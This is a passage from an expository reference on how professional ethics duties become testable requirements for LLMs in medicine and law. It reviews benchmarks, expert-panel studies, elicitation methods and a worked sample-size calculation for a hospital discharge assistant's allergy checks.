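The headline figure, unsafe or misleading advice in up to 29.91% of answers, is for the worst model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, 3.75%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 4.75%. GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model at the time, had a rate of 16%.

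The published risk rates probably count some answers twice. By definition, an answer with both problems should count once, but the published rates are exactly what one gets by adding the two totals, which for the worst model are 169 and 102 out of 906. Giving illegal advice and contradicting the rules overlap so much that some answers probably had both problems. If so, the worst model's true rate is between 18.7% and 29.9%.

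The automatic scorer was also wrong about 10% of the time on rule-breaking and 12% of the time on unsafe advice. These errors could easily change the ranking of the best models, though they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4% and 30%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that all the models were poor at citing rules and at showing empathy. Their results support the conclusion about empathy but not the one about citing rules. The best model earned the empathy point in 291 of 906 answers, but the full-size DeepSeek-R1 cited a relevant rule or principle in 736 answers, compared with seven for GPT-4 Turbo.

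Some of the failures would worry a clinic in any country. When an infertile couple asked about using sperm from the wife's brother, one of the top models encouraged them. For other questions, the right answer depends on the country. Chinese rules allow egg donation only from eggs left over after the donor's own fertility treatment, whereas American clinics routinely recruit donors who are not patients. A model that described American practice accurately would fail the Chinese test. The test therefore measures compliance with one country's code, so it is much more useful to a clinic in Shanghai than to one in Chicago.

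### How much models differ on ethical dilemmas

Many dilemmas have no specific rule that settles them. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short cases without assigning correct answers and measured how far models agreed. The cases cover clinical practice, technology, research ethics and public health, and each ends in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. Five models answered every case three times, with the randomness setting at its minimum. Of the 900 answers, 897 were usable, and the other three were refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a single case.

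DeepSeek-R1 endorsed the proposed action in 44.4% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42.4%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.9% each. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, did so in 16.7%. Only the differences between Llama and the other four were statistically significant.

Any two models gave the same answer 79% of the time. Because two models can agree by chance on a yes-or-no question, Mitsuyama and colleagues also calculated kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was 0.55, which is usually described as moderate agreement.

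The five models disagreed on 27 of the 59 cases that they all answered. In 13 of those, Llama was the only one to differ, so without it the other four would have disagreed on 14 cases, or about one in four. This is still a lot if a patient's treatment depends on which product the hospital bought. Even among the 17 cases that the researchers had rated easy, the five models disagreed on nine.

Each model's answers were fairly consistent between runs. Claude and Llama never changed an answer, while DeepSeek-R1 did not give the same answer in all three runs on nine of the 60 cases. Mitsuyama and colleagues also examined seven cases in which every model answered no, and found that the main justifications differed materially in two of them.

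The typical case is 18 words long, so it omits most of what an ethics committee would ask about. The team also included no formally trained ethicist. Mitsuyama and colleagues say they measured variation, not ethical correctness, so five models could agree on every case and still all be wrong.

In an earlier study, Mugu and colleagues gave 44 cases about patient autonomy to five physicians and three models from 2024 or earlier. The physicians mostly agreed with one another (kappa 0.77), and so did the models (0.73), but agreement between each model and the physicians' majority view ranged from 0 to 0.32. The researchers then revised the prompts until this agreement stopped improving, at between 0.73 and 0.82.

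That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the same 44 cases were used to rework the prompts and to measure the result. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old with a broken elbow to hospital, and the question is whether a surgeon may carry out a non-urgent operation. Gemini's answer was yes. When the question was reworded to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", its answer was no. The new wording strongly hints at the answer, and a doctor who already knew to ask about consent would have little need for the model's advice.

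### Can a professional code apply to software?

A professional code presupposes someone who holds a licence and can lose it. A careless doctor may be sued, disciplined and barred from practice, but an LLM cannot be struck off a medical register. Codes also use words such as "reasonable", which leave much to the professional's judgement. Bisson and colleagues question whether autonomous agents can meet the ethical standards that apply to human practitioners, and warn against mistaking good performance for competence. On this view, it is a category mistake to ask whether a chatbot has kept its duty of candour.

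The usual reply is that the duties can bind the people who choose and use the model. The ABA's committee and the judiciaries consistently take this approach. They hold the lawyer responsible for the filing, the judge for the judgment, and the firm or court for the choice of tool, so nobody has to decide whether software can have duties. This seems right within its limits, and it fits both the discharge assistant and the legal research assistant, since a professional signs off on the work of each.

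The reply is weaker when nobody qualified checks the output before it reaches the person it affects. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only source of advice for some people who go to court without a lawyer, and that they can rarely check what it produces. Judges are to tell these litigants that they are responsible for what they submit. This protects the court, but it leaves the checking to the people least able to do it.

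Medicine could face the same gap. Bisson and colleagues cite a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2025 that would recognise AI systems as practitioners eligible to prescribe drugs. With no prescribing doctor to hold responsible, the duty would have to fall on the system's provider or deployer. A doctors' code doesn't bind a software company, so a legislature or a contract would have to impose that duty.

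A duty placed on the user also doesn't specify how good the tool must be. Two lawyers might check their citations equally carefully, while one uses a product that gets 2% of them wrong and the other uses one that gets 20% wrong. Both have met their duty, but the second lawyer's clients face a greater risk.

Rules also differ between countries, and sometimes within one. Australia has no uniform approach to AI in court because each court and tribunal makes its own rules, according to a speech published by its Administrative Review Tribunal. Broad duties vary less than detailed rules, such as when a client must consent or who may donate eggs. Courts on several continents agree that judges must decide cases themselves, and a duty to check citations would make sense almost anywhere. But the detailed rules are the easiest to test, so a company that sells one fertility chatbot in ten countries may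 need ten sets of test questions and someone to rewrite them whenever a legislature changes the rules.

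## How are requirements derived by asking people?

Licensing bodies wrote most of their rules before LLMs existed, and those rules cover little of what goes wrong when a nurse or a lawyer uses an LLM on a busy day. Researchers therefore also ask people what these systems should have to do. Software engineers call the process of finding out a system's requirements from people or documents elicitation.

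The main methods are interviews, focus groups and Delphi studies (surveys repeated over several rounds). Some teams combine several sources, and one team let LLMs write the first draft. The method affects which requirements emerge, and the choice of participants probably matters at least as much.

### Interviews with professionals

An interviewer talks to one person at a time, usually from a prepared list of questions with room for follow-ups. Researchers then transcribe the recordings, label each passage with a short code such as "delete real name", and group the codes into themes. Finally, they derive requirements by asking what a system would have to do about each theme.

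For *I Always Felt that Something Was Wrong*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 professionals who had used LLM tools at work. The interviews were in Chinese and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. The group included two lawyers, two court clerks, a surgeon and a nurse. Most of the others worked in finance, accounting, creative jobs, technology or universities.

Participants most feared leaking confidential information. One lawyer called leaking client information "tantamount to professional suicide". To prevent leaks, participants removed names, changed details and left out whatever they could. Thirteen found it hard to know which safety measures to take, and eleven struggled to apply existing rules to LLMs. A financial analyst explained that her workplace's ban on storing data on an outside cloud drive is easy to obey because she knows which button not to press. A chat has no such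 button, so users can accidentally reveal confidential material one sentence at a time.

In a shorter paper on the same interviews, *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) turn these worries into design requirements. A tool should detect and mask personal data and trade secrets as the user types. It should warn a lawyer when a prompt might expose a client, and leave the final decision on every suggestion to the professional. They do not report building or testing such a tool.

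The finding that people alter their prompts is useful because this habit has a drawback that a confidentiality rule does not mention. A lawyer who changes the facts to protect her client may get an answer about a slightly different case. Removing details also gives incomplete protection because, as a lecturer in the study noted, a model may infer confidential information from what remains. A good masking requirement would therefore have to specify what to keep as well as what to hide. For instance, the tool could replace the client's name but keep the dates that determine whether the claim is out of time.

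Interviews record what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. Someone who has pasted an entire client file into a chatbot has good reason not to mention it, and Hu and colleagues suggest checking interview accounts against usage logs. Interviews also can't establish whether the fear of leaks is justified, because that depends on the provider's contracts and systems. The shorter paper quotes a management consultant, but the longer paper's list of participants doesn't include that occupation, which is a reason for some caution about individual quotations.

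Lay users can also supply requirements. For *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people, half of them students, how they would judge whether an LLM meets broad standards such as fairness. Their answers yielded 68 criteria. In a follow-up survey of 379 people, privacy had the highest average importance rating (87 out of 100), just ahead of safety and security, while accountability averaged 77.

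The interviewees knew the most about privacy and were unsure what accountability or auditing would involve. One of them, a teacher, said that before the discussion she would have ranked explainability and privacy highest, but afterwards she chose accountability. This is only one case, but it suggests that such rankings partly reflect what people have already heard of.

### Focus groups on public health

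In a focus group, several people discuss a topic together, so one person's remark can remind another of something she would not have mentioned alone. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method in the United States for *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, with sessions on vaccines, opioid use disorder and partner violence. They recruited ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, and held separate sessions for the two groups. The public participants in the opioid and violence sessions had lived through these problems.

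Each 90-minute video session began with how participants currently find or provide health information. They then watched recorded answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overview. Finally, they wrote down possible harms to individuals, relationships, communities and society, and discussed them. The researchers coded the transcripts and sorted the risks into four groups:

- risks to individuals, such as a mishandled emergency
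- risks to human-centred care, such as patients trusting their doctors less
- risks to the information ecosystem, such as cheap misinformation
- risks to technology accountability, such as unclear liability and privacy breaches

One recorded question was whether a "toxic" partner can be nice for a long time. The LLM answered that such relationships can change if both partners are committed. Professionals and survivors objected, because the person asking might be describing abuse. One professional had built an app for survivors with an emergency exit button that switches the screen to something ordinary, such as the weather. An engineer could adopt the button as a requirement straight away, and it would be hard to derive from a principle like safety.

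The experts and the public participants noticed different things. An answer about long-term opioid use for chronic pain stressed the benefits and played down the risks. One expert said its tone was perhaps the most positive she had ever seen in material on the subject, but no public participant raised a concern. The public participants talked more about benefits, such as free information for people without health insurance. A developer who consulted only one group would have missed either the misleading answer or some of the reasons for having the tool.

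The final exercise asked only about negative consequences, so it produced a list of harms with no indication of how likely or serious each one is. Zhou and colleagues also offer questions for developers rather than requirements, such as how the risk of missing a crisis compares with the risk of seeing one where there is none. The answer differs between a vaccine chatbot and one for abuse survivors, so leaving the question open is reasonable, but someone still has to decide. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may well handle the same questions better, although a better model would not fix the lack of an exit button.

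### How a Delphi study runs

The organisers of a Delphi study choose a panel of experts, who answer anonymously. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior doctor to disagree with a famous professor. In the first round, the panellists suggest or rate statements. The organisers revise the list and send it back with a summary of the group's answers, and the panellists may change their minds. After a set number of rounds, or once the ratings stop changing, the organisers keep the statements that pass a threshold.

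Sul and Kim, in *Consensus on the Potential of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, published a two-round study of Korean experts in 2025. Of the 20 panellists, 17 answered the first round and 16 the second, in which they rated 84 items from 1 to 5. An item had to meet three criteria to count as valid:

- **Content validity ratio of at least 0.49.** The ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), where N is the number of panellists and n is the number who gave the item a 4 or 5. With 16 panellists, 12 had to do so.
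- **Convergence of at most 0.50.** This is half the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, so the middle half of the ratings may span no more than one point.
- **Consensus of at least 0.75.** This is 1 minus the distance between the quartiles divided by the median.

The consensus criterion is redundant. An item with enough support has a median of at least 4, so if its spread is also one point or less, its consensus score must be at least 0.75.

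The convergence criterion can exclude an item because some panellists rate it more highly. If four panellists give an item a 3 and twelve give it a 4, it passes. If eight of those twelve then raise their rating to 5, the item fails because the spread has grown, even though its support has increased. Compatibility with existing healthcare systems had enough support but failed on spread, and its published scores match this pattern.

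In total, 52 of the 84 items passed:

| Subject | Items rated | Items valid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible uses | 15 | 14 |
| Benefits | 13 | 10 |
| Risks | 21 | 5 |
| Reliability requirements | 14 | 13 |
| Requirements for safe use | 21 | 10 |

The panel rated hallucination the highest of the risks. Security vulnerabilities, re-identification of patients and misdiagnosis all failed, and at most half the panel rated any of them 4 or 5. The same was true of clearer procedures for patient consent, a proposed requirement for safe use.

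Sul and Kim interpret these results as disagreement, which they think may reflect differences in familiarity with AI and tolerance of risk. That may be right for some items, but the validity ratio measures support rather than agreement. If all 16 panellists had given an item a 2, they would have agreed perfectly and the item would still have failed. We therefore can't tell from the count of 52 which requirements were disputed and which were unpopular.

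The panel's make-up may matter too. Ten of the 17 first-round respondents were AI researchers or developers, four were healthcare professionals, and the published breakdown lists no patients. Six of the 20 panellists also advised on the Korean regulator's guidelines for generative AI medical devices, so any agreement between the guidelines and the survey is not independent support for either.

### Did general wording make agreement easier?

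*Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* (Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked a European panel of 27 experts, 21 of them from Portugal, to rate 63 recommendations. The recommendations were for AI that uses patients' questionnaires and data from wearable devices, not for LLMs in particular. At least 80% of the panel agreed or strongly agreed with 55 of the recommendations (87%), whereas 62% of items passed in Korea.

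A softer threshold does not explain the gap, because the Korean standard required the support of only 75% of the panel, and the ratings of all 55 European recommendations were also close enough together to pass the Korean test of spread. But the threshold greatly affects the length of the list. At the 80% used, a recommendation needed 22 of the 27 votes, and two failed with 21. At 70%, which is also within the usual range, 62 of the 63 recommendations would have passed, compared with only 36 at 90%.

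Wording probably explains part of the high agreement. The table pairs some recommendations that passed with more demanding ones on similar subjects that failed.

| Passed | Agreement | Failed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be transparent and accountable so that patients understand how their data is used | 96% | Tell people how their data was used to develop the model, including what was left out | 74% |
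| Document development and performance, and share this with relevant stakeholders | 93% | Regularly publish reports on the system's performance | 67% |
| Adopt consent models that are dynamic and continuously updated | 89% | Periodically review and reaffirm consent | 74% |

A hospital could comply with most of the recommendations in the left-hand column without changing much. Some recommendations also included reassurances that seem to make them hard to oppose, such as the one for audits and certification "without stifling innovation", which 96% voted for.

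But general wording only partly explains which recommendations passed. A very vague one, to assess benefits from several stakeholders' perspectives, failed with 78% agreement, while a fairly concrete one, to audit the causes of data breaches, passed unanimously. Nearly all of the eight that failed would have given patients or the public more information or control, such as a way for patients to contest the AI's output, which got 70%. Seringa and colleagues suggest that the experts worried about feasibility, intellectual property and patients' safety.

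The panel's makeup may also have contributed. Eight panellists worked for technology companies and two represented patients. Six dissenting or neutral votes were enough to reject a recommendation, so the company panellists could have blocked any recommendation by voting together, while the patient representatives could not. Because the survey was fully anonymous, nobody can check whether the company panellists did this.

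Seringa and colleagues propose that organisations with few resources treat the eight unanimous recommendations as non-negotiable minimum requirements. This seems to me a mistake as a general way to choose requirements, because unanimity selects them for being uncontroversial. The list includes cybersecurity training for staff but not a patient's ability to challenge a wrong output.

A Delphi study can also report disagreement as a finding. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a panel of 14 that considered trials of AI that screens patients without a specialist, using a tool for diabetic eye disease as its example. The organisers published nine statements with strong agreement, two with moderate agreement and four that split the panel. One of the four was that evaluating clinical AI is not significantly different from evaluating any other treatment. When the panel discussed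 the split statements in a video meeting, members accepted that differences exist but disagreed about their size. Reporting this disagreement is more useful to a regulator than leaving the statement out, although panellists give up their anonymity when they meet.

### Combining several sources

Triangulation means using several kinds of source to investigate a similar question and comparing the results. In a healthcare project led from Monash University in Australia, researchers reviewed 39 papers, interviewed 17 practitioners, and used LLM agents to mine 22,296 Reddit discussion threads. Privacy and safety recurred across the sources, while some deployment problems appeared in only one. The researchers use agreement between sources to decide how confident to be in each requirement and which requirements to prioritize.

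As with reviews that draw on the same studies, agreement is weaker evidence if the sources influence one another, for instance because the practitioners have read the papers. A concern from a single source may also be the most valuable. The exit button for abuse survivors came from one professional with unusual experience, and it would rank low if concerns were ranked by number of mentions. It therefore makes sense to rank the familiar concerns by agreement and have someone read each concern that was mentioned only once.

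### Requirements drafted by LLM agents

Interviews and panels take weeks or months, so *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) tests whether LLMs can write a first draft of the requirements from a short description of a system. One agent, playing a requirements engineer, proposes requirements. A second agent checks their quality, a third criticises them as an "ethics advocate", and a fourth writes up the final version. The researchers capped the criticism at two rounds because the agents tended to keep adding requirements.

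They tried this on a detector of fake Arabic reviews and an app that translates Saudi Sign Language. For comparison, they interviewed one researcher who had worked on each system, using a deck of cards about AI ethics. The two interviews lasted about half an hour each and produced 21 requirements. The agents' drafts covered 14 of them. The output from a single prompt to the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, also covered 14.

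The conversation between agents did not improve coverage of the human requirements, which was 67% both with and without it when each requirement is counted once. Yamani and colleagues report 81% with the conversation and 75% without it because they count a human requirement several times if several generated ones match it.

The agents contributed 16 extra requirements that the researchers judged relevant, compared with five from the single prompt. The agents' requirements also tended to be more specific, such as a 72-hour limit for answering appeals. A precise limit is easy to test, but the model had no particular basis for choosing 72 hours over 24, and a busy team might leave the number in.

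Both approaches missed five of the human requirements. One was that everyone who appears in the training videos must sign a consent form. Another was that the review detector should ignore expressions whose meaning differs between Arabic dialects. Newer models would probably include the consent requirement. The dialect rule depends more on experience with the system, which a short description may not convey.

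The evaluation used one run per system, and neither system was medical or legal. One draft from the single prompt included a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, but this detail did not appear consistently when the researchers repeated the prompt. Yamani and colleagues also warn of ethics-washing, in which a company generates a list of requirements to satisfy a regulator without consulting anyone. The risk is real because the list would look much like one based on months of interviews.

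### The methods compared

The ratings of cost and repeatability below are rough judgements based on these studies.

| Method | Who speaks | Cost | Repeatability | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Individuals, often professionals | Moderate: about an hour each, plus transcription and coding | Fairly low: another team may ask and code differently | Conduct that people hide or do not notice |
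| Focus groups | Small groups, sometimes with lived experience | Moderate to high: recruitment and scheduling are difficult | Low: much depends on who is in the session | Views that people keep to themselves in company |
| Delphi study | Invited experts | Moderate: several months, but little time per expert | Moderate: others can reuse the items and thresholds with a new panel | Requirements that divide the panel |
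| Triangulation | Several groups | High: it combines the costs of its parts | Moderate: the comparison can follow written rules | Concerns that only one source raises |
| LLM drafting | Nobody directly | Very low: minutes per draft | Low in detail: drafts vary between runs | Local facts and practices |

For the hospital's discharge assistant, a cheap and sensible approach might be to have an LLM draft the requirements, then interview doctors and pharmacists, then run a focus group with recently discharged patients. A Delphi panel would be more useful for a national standard, which many organisations have to accept.

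### Who is usually missing

The people with the most at stake rarely take part. Hu and colleagues interviewed 24 professionals, who worried a great deal about clients and patients, but the study included no clients or patients. Patients or their advocates held two of the 27 seats on the European panel and two of the 14 on the panel about clinical trials. None of these studies set out to recruit defendants or other parties to court cases. Defendants would be hard to recruit, since anything they say about a pending case could harm them and their lawyers may advise them not to take part. Researchers could instead approach people whose cases have ended, perhaps through legal aid charities.

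Professionals can speak for absent groups to some extent. In the focus groups, one professional reported that over 60% of the Black transgender women in a clinical trial had trouble getting a stable internet connection or a working device. Another had tried to adapt health information with an LLM for Spanish speakers who read at the level of a ten-year-old, but could not get a usable text. People in either position are unlikely to join a 90-minute video call about AI. Reaching them would take interpreters, phone calls and visits, which cost money.

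It is unclear whether more patients would have changed the votes on consent in Korea or on contesting outputs in Europe. But when Benk and colleagues asked lay users to compare four criteria for accountability, including the chance to challenge an output with a human, no criterion clearly beat the others, so these users did not treat that chance as optional.

### Is consensus a reason to accept a moral claim?

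Agreement can be evidence because, if many people judge a question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. This reasoning works reasonably well for a claim such as "performance should be monitored after deployment", where experts have seen systems deteriorate and can judge what would have detected the problem.

A Delphi study makes panellists' judgements less independent, because they see the group's ratings before they rate again, and some may simply move towards the average. Expertise is also less relevant to moral questions. A developer may know how often a model leaves an allergy out of a letter, but that gives her no special authority over how much risk patients should bear so that letters are written faster. Professions have also agreed on things that now look wrong. In the early 1960s, most American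 doctors thought it best to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and a panel of them would presumably have reached consensus. Sul and Kim acknowledge of their own method that consensus does not necessarily identify the most accurate answer.

There is also a political argument for consensus, which does not depend on experts being right. People are more willing to follow rules they helped to write, and a requirement that hospitals, developers and patients all accept is more likely to last in practice. This argument is good only for a panel that includes the people who bear the consequences, because agreement among developers and doctors does not show that patients would accept a requirement.

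A vote is most useful when it is reported with the reasons for it. For example, 19 of the 27 European experts wanted patients to be able to contest what an AI system concludes about them. The argument for this is that a patient may be the only person who knows that her record is wrong, and more votes would not make that argument stronger.

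## How does a principle become a requirement that can be tested?

Once people agree that a discharge assistant should be safe, someone has to turn that value into a statement that a test could prove false. Researchers have proposed several procedures for doing this. Their vocabularies differ, but the steps largely overlap:

1. State what people will use the system for and whom it could harm.
2. Choose the values at stake.
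3. Write the requirement.
4. Set the acceptance criterion.
5. Name an owner, who answers for the requirement and can stop the system.
6. Test the system before use.
7. Monitor it during use, and go back to an earlier step when something changes.

The order matters most for the fourth step. A team that sees the test results before choosing a threshold can pick one that its system already meets.

### Two ways to organise the steps

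Value-based engineering is the more elaborate of two recent methods. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) explains it using the example of a telemedicine start-up whose doctors would see patients by video and refer them to specialists whom other doctors rated highly. Sarah Spiekermann also wrote the first drafts of IEEE 7000, a standard process for handling ethical concerns in system design that IEEE published in 2021.

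The method begins with three questions for the people whom the system may affect, including those who will never use it. What good and bad consequences can they foresee? How would widespread use affect people's character? Which values are so important that protecting them should be a universal law? These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics respectively. A fourth question should draw on the ethical tradition of the region where the system will run.

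The start-up's business plan listed 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The three questions produced 467 ideas, of which 214 were about harm. The most original ideas came from the question about character. One was that rating one another could make doctors competitive and dishonest. A "value expert" then spent several days grouping the ideas into 14 clusters, each around a core value.

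Executives rank the value clusters and sign the ranking. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that if nobody wants to sign a decision, the team should probably rethink it. The team then breaks each core value into "value qualities", derives requirements from those, and sets minimum thresholds. A numbered register links every requirement to its value, so an auditor can see why it exists and who approved it.

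The start-up's chief executive did not want to hear that his product could cause distrust among doctors. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and he eventually gave up the rankings. The exercise had identified the problem that mattered. But this is a single case described by the people who ran the exercise, and with 214 predicted harms, some were likely to come true.

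*The Ethical Requirements Stack* (Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson, 2026) proposes a lighter structure for Agile teams, which build software in short cycles and revise their plans after each one. The stack has four layers: themes (broad principles), epics (strategic goals), features (functions of the system) and stories (small tasks for a developer). The table applies both methods to drug allergies in a discharge summary, using invented entries.

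| Level of detail | Value-based engineering | Ethical Requirements Stack |
|---|---|---|
| Broadest | Core value: patient safety | Theme: patient safety |
| Narrower | Value quality: complete allergy information | Epic: family doctors know every allergy before they prescribe |
| Specific | Requirement: the draft includes every drug allergy in the record | Feature: the assistant fills in an allergy section from the record |
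| Most specific | Threshold: at most 1 omission in 1,000 relevant drafts | Story: "As a family doctor, I want to see each allergy so that I can prescribe safely" |

Value-based engineering produces something an evaluator can check, while the stack gives developers something they can start building. Agbese and colleagues consider IEEE 7000 too linear for Agile work. This criticism is partly fair, since the initial analysis takes a lot of time, and Spiekermann and Winkler admit that their method involves some "backpedaling" from Agile habits. However, they also want teams to test prototypes repeatedly and collect feedback after launch.

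The stack can look orderly even when one layer doesn't match the layer above it. In the published privacy example, the feature is a consent screen with permission controls, but the story below it lets users view, change or delete their data. An engineer could finish the story without building the feature. The story also sets no deadline for a deletion.

So far, the evidence for the stack comes from two three-hour workshops in which ten researchers wrote requirements for an imaginary fitness app. Of the 869 requirements, 620 came from ChatGPT, which wrote mostly stories, while the researchers concentrated on the broader layers. Nobody built the app, so the workshops show that the format can hold many requirements, but not that it leads to better software.

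### A worked example: the missing allergy

Suppose a hospital wants to use its discharge assistant for adult inpatients. The patient most at risk is someone whose discharge letter omits a drug allergy, so her family doctor prescribes that drug. The main value here is safety. Privacy and autonomy also matter, but they need their own requirements.

This reference began with the requirement that "the draft must include every drug allergy in the patient's record." On its own, this requirement favours an assistant that lists too many allergies. If the draft repeats a penicillin allergy that a specialist has since ruled out, the patient may get worse antibiotics for years. The hospital therefore needs a second requirement, with its own threshold, that the draft list only allergies that the current record supports.

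The hospital decides that the assistant may omit the allergy from at most 1 in 1,000 drafts for patients with a recorded drug allergy, and it wants 95% confidence that the assistant meets this limit. The earlier version of the test, which allowed two omissions in 2,000 records, is too weak to give that confidence. An assistant with a true omission rate of 3 in 1,000 would still pass it about 6% of the time.

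To find a better sample size, imagine an assistant that only just reaches the limit, with a true omission rate of 0.001. It gets any one draft right with probability 1 − 0.001, and it gets n independent drafts right with probability (1 − 0.001)^n. The hospital wants such an assistant to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), which is about 2,995. So the hospital needs roughly 3,000 relevant drafts without a single omission.

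If the hospital wants to allow one omission, it has to add the probability of exactly one error:

(0.999)^n + n × 0.001 × (0.999)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

This requires about 4,740 drafts. The larger test takes more work but is less likely to fail a good product. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, would fail the 3,000-draft test about 26% of the time and the 4,740-draft test about 8%.

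The hospital has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it runs the smaller one, finds an omission and then adds drafts to reach 4,740, the product gets a second chance to pass. The probability of accepting an assistant whose omission rate is exactly at the limit then rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **The cases are independent.** Three thousand drafts for 300 patients with ten admissions each contain much less information than drafts for 3,000 different patients, because the same unusual record may cause the same error every time.
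- **The cases resemble real use.** Old records that staff have tidied up for research may be easier than the ones a doctor faces on a Friday evening. A good overall result also says little about a small group, such as patients who needed an interpreter. To show the same limit for them separately, the hospital would need about 3,000 of their records.
- **The reviewers reliably detect errors.** If pharmacists notice only nine omissions in ten, the hospital needs about 3,330 drafts with no detected omission.

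The hospital could make the chief pharmacist the owner, provided she has the authority to switch the assistant off. Two pharmacists would independently compare each test draft with the record, and she would sign the result.

Monitoring a rate this low is difficult. If pharmacists check 200 relevant letters a month, an assistant that just meets the limit will produce about one omission every five months, and they could easily go a year without noticing that the rate had doubled. A tenfold rise would produce about two omissions a month, which is much easier to notice. The hospital should repeat the full test whenever the provider changes the model or someone rewrites the standing instructions, and use the monthly sample to catch large increases between tests.

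### Requirements that tighten with risk

Few hospitals could double-check 3,000 drafts for every requirement, so most proposals require more evidence where an error would do more harm. Spiekermann and Winkler let a team handle most requirements within its normal development process, but require a separate high-risk path if a failure could harm someone's life or health or break the law. On that path, the team asks what would happen if the system did not meet the requirement, lists the realistic threats and chooses a control for each.

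The allergy requirement belongs on the high-risk path. One threat is that the LLM drops an item from a long list. A strong control would be to have ordinary software copy the allergies from the record into the letter, so that the LLM never writes that section. This could reduce omissions with far less effort than repeated testing, although it would miss an allergy that appears only in a scanned letter.

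Two medical proposals sort whole applications into levels. *Clinical insights* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025), a review of language models in medicine, defines three levels of ethical compliance, and a system must satisfy the lower levels before it moves up. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers LLMs that grade the output of other LLMs. Its framework has three tiers, each with a maximum error rate for the whole grading process.

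| Risk | Levels in the clinical review | Tiers in MedJUDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Level 1: supervised tasks such as note-writing; requires avoidance of harm, autonomy and dependability | Tier A: research and teaching; error below 30% |
| Middle | Level 2: decisions without direct patient contact, such as triage; adds fairness, interpretability, auditability, knowledge management and accountability | Tier B: indirect effect on care, with mandatory human checks; error below 10% |
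| Highest | Level 3: systems that talk to patients; adds beneficence, justice, explainability and benevolence | Tier C: direct effect on care, such as medication alerts; error below 5% |

The discharge assistant would be at Level 1, but an LLM that graded its summaries for a doctor to review would probably be in Tier B. The levels depend mostly on who supervises the system and whether it deals with patients directly, while the tiers depend more on what an error could lead to. The second basis seems better, because an error in a summary can lead to a fatal prescription even when the system is supervised.

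Adding principles one level at a time also has odd results. Fairness first appears at Level 2, so a Level 1 assistant could write worse letters for patients who speak little English and still comply. Accountability first appears at Level 2 too, even though Level 1 depends on a professional who takes responsibility for the output. A hospital would do better to apply every principle at every level and vary the strength of the evidence it requires. In May 2025, Neveditsin and colleagues knew of no system that met Level 3, but they set no thresholds for checking whether a newer model does.

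MedJUDGE requires different evidence for each tier. For Tier A, experts from one site may validate the LLM judge. Tier B requires specialists from several sites. Tier C requires specialists from several institutions, who repeat the validation at each other's sites, and an outside audit of the bias tests. Current practice falls far short of these requirements. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 36 reported no bias testing and 13 involved no human experts in validating the judge.

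### How three good checks produce a 39% error rate

Li and colleagues illustrate their error limits with an example in which three LLM judges check a discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. Each judge is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so at least one is wrong for about 39% of summaries, which exceeds even the Tier A limit.

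The 39% is the chance that at least one of the three judges is wrong about a letter. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.3%. The 39% is also not the share of letters that contain a medical error, because a judge is also wrong when it flags a good letter.

Judges that use the same underlying model probably make many of the same mistakes. Li and colleagues write that this would push the error rate above 39%, but their own formula gives about 19% for the correlation they assume. The lower figure makes sense because when judges fail on the same summaries, fewer summaries are affected, although each has more wrong grades.

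Shared mistakes do more damage when three judges answer the same question and the majority wins. If the judges were independent, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. With the assumed correlation, it is wrong about 11% of the time, which is not much better than the 15% for a single judge. Li and colleagues therefore recommend judges from different model families, and a judge from a different family than the model under test. In the allergy test, too, 3,000 clean results would prove little if the hospital replaced its pharmacists with an LLM that overlooks the same kinds of allergy as the assistant.

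The limits have a fairly weak basis. The 30% limit comes roughly from how often doctors disagree when they grade LLM answers, and the 10% and 5% limits are simply stricter numbers for riskier uses. The 85% comes from statistics on agreement between graders, which don't measure accuracy. Li and colleagues call all these values preliminary. The arithmetic is still useful for planning. For example, to keep the chance of any error in a chain of three independent judges below 5%, each judge must be right more than 98.3% of the time.

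### MERCI Cards and the Racial Justice Act

California's Racial Justice Act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence by showing racial disparity in how the state charged or sentenced similar cases. Public defenders rarely have statisticians to help. A nonprofit called Redo.io drafts reports for them. Ordinary code calculates the statistics, and an LLM explains the results and the limitations of the data. An attorney must review each report before filing it.

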